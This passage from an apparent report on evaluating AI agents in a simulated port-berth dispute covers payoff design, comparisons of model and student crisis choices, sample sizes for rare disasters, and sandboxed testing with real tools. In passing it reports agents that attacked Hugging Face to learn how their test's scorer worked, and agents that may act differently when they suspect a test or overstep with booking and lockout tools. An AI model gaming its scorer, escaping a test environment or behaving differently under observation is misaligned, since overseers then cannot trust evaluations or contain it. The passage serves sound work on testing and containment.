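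**Payoffs that allow compromise.** The agents need to be able to make a deal that leaves both better off than fighting, such as sharing the berth or trading it for another one. They should also be able to propose terms the designers did not think of. The score should count all the damage a lockout does to both companies, so that an agent cannot win by wrecking the port. If an agent still refuses every concession under these rules, that is much more worrying than the same refusal in Payne's game.

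*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students at American universities by giving the models the same briefings and options the students had received in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second. The students had three to six options for each decision, so choosing at random would have matched them 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students no more often than chance.

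A model can disagree with students and still be right, and students may not choose as real ministers would. The shipping companies would do better to compare a model with the managers who now handle disputes at the port. But like the students, those managers would know they were playing a game, and might take risks they would never take at work.

An agent that does something disastrous in one game out of fifty has a 65 percent chance of getting through 21 games without doing it. Small changes in common behaviour also take many runs to detect. If a threat reduced the attack rate from 30 to 20 percent, the companies would need about 290 runs with the threat and 290 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance.

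**Real tools in a closed setting.** An agent may act differently when it has the password to cancel a rival's bookings than when it picks that option from a list. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its owner will use it, with its own instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the basic model. The companies could give their agents accounts on a working copy of the booking system and let them trade for several simulated weeks before a dispute begins. Those weeks of ordinary work would give the agents less reason to suspect a test and allow time for small oversteps to build up. In some runs, the agents could also read the short programs that control each other's lockouts, as in the experiments with visible programs described earlier.

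The copy must have no connection to the real port or the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mostly to learn how their test's scorer worked, so the companies should keep the scoring on a separate computer and try to break out of the test system themselves before running any agent in it.

They would also have to repeat the test after updates, since the results apply only to the version they tested. A short test of 50 disputes after each weekly update would catch large changes. But even if none of the 50 ended in disaster, the chance of disaster could still be as high as about 6 percent per dispute (the 95 percent upper confidence bound), so the companies should run the full test before giving a new version the power to lock anyone out.
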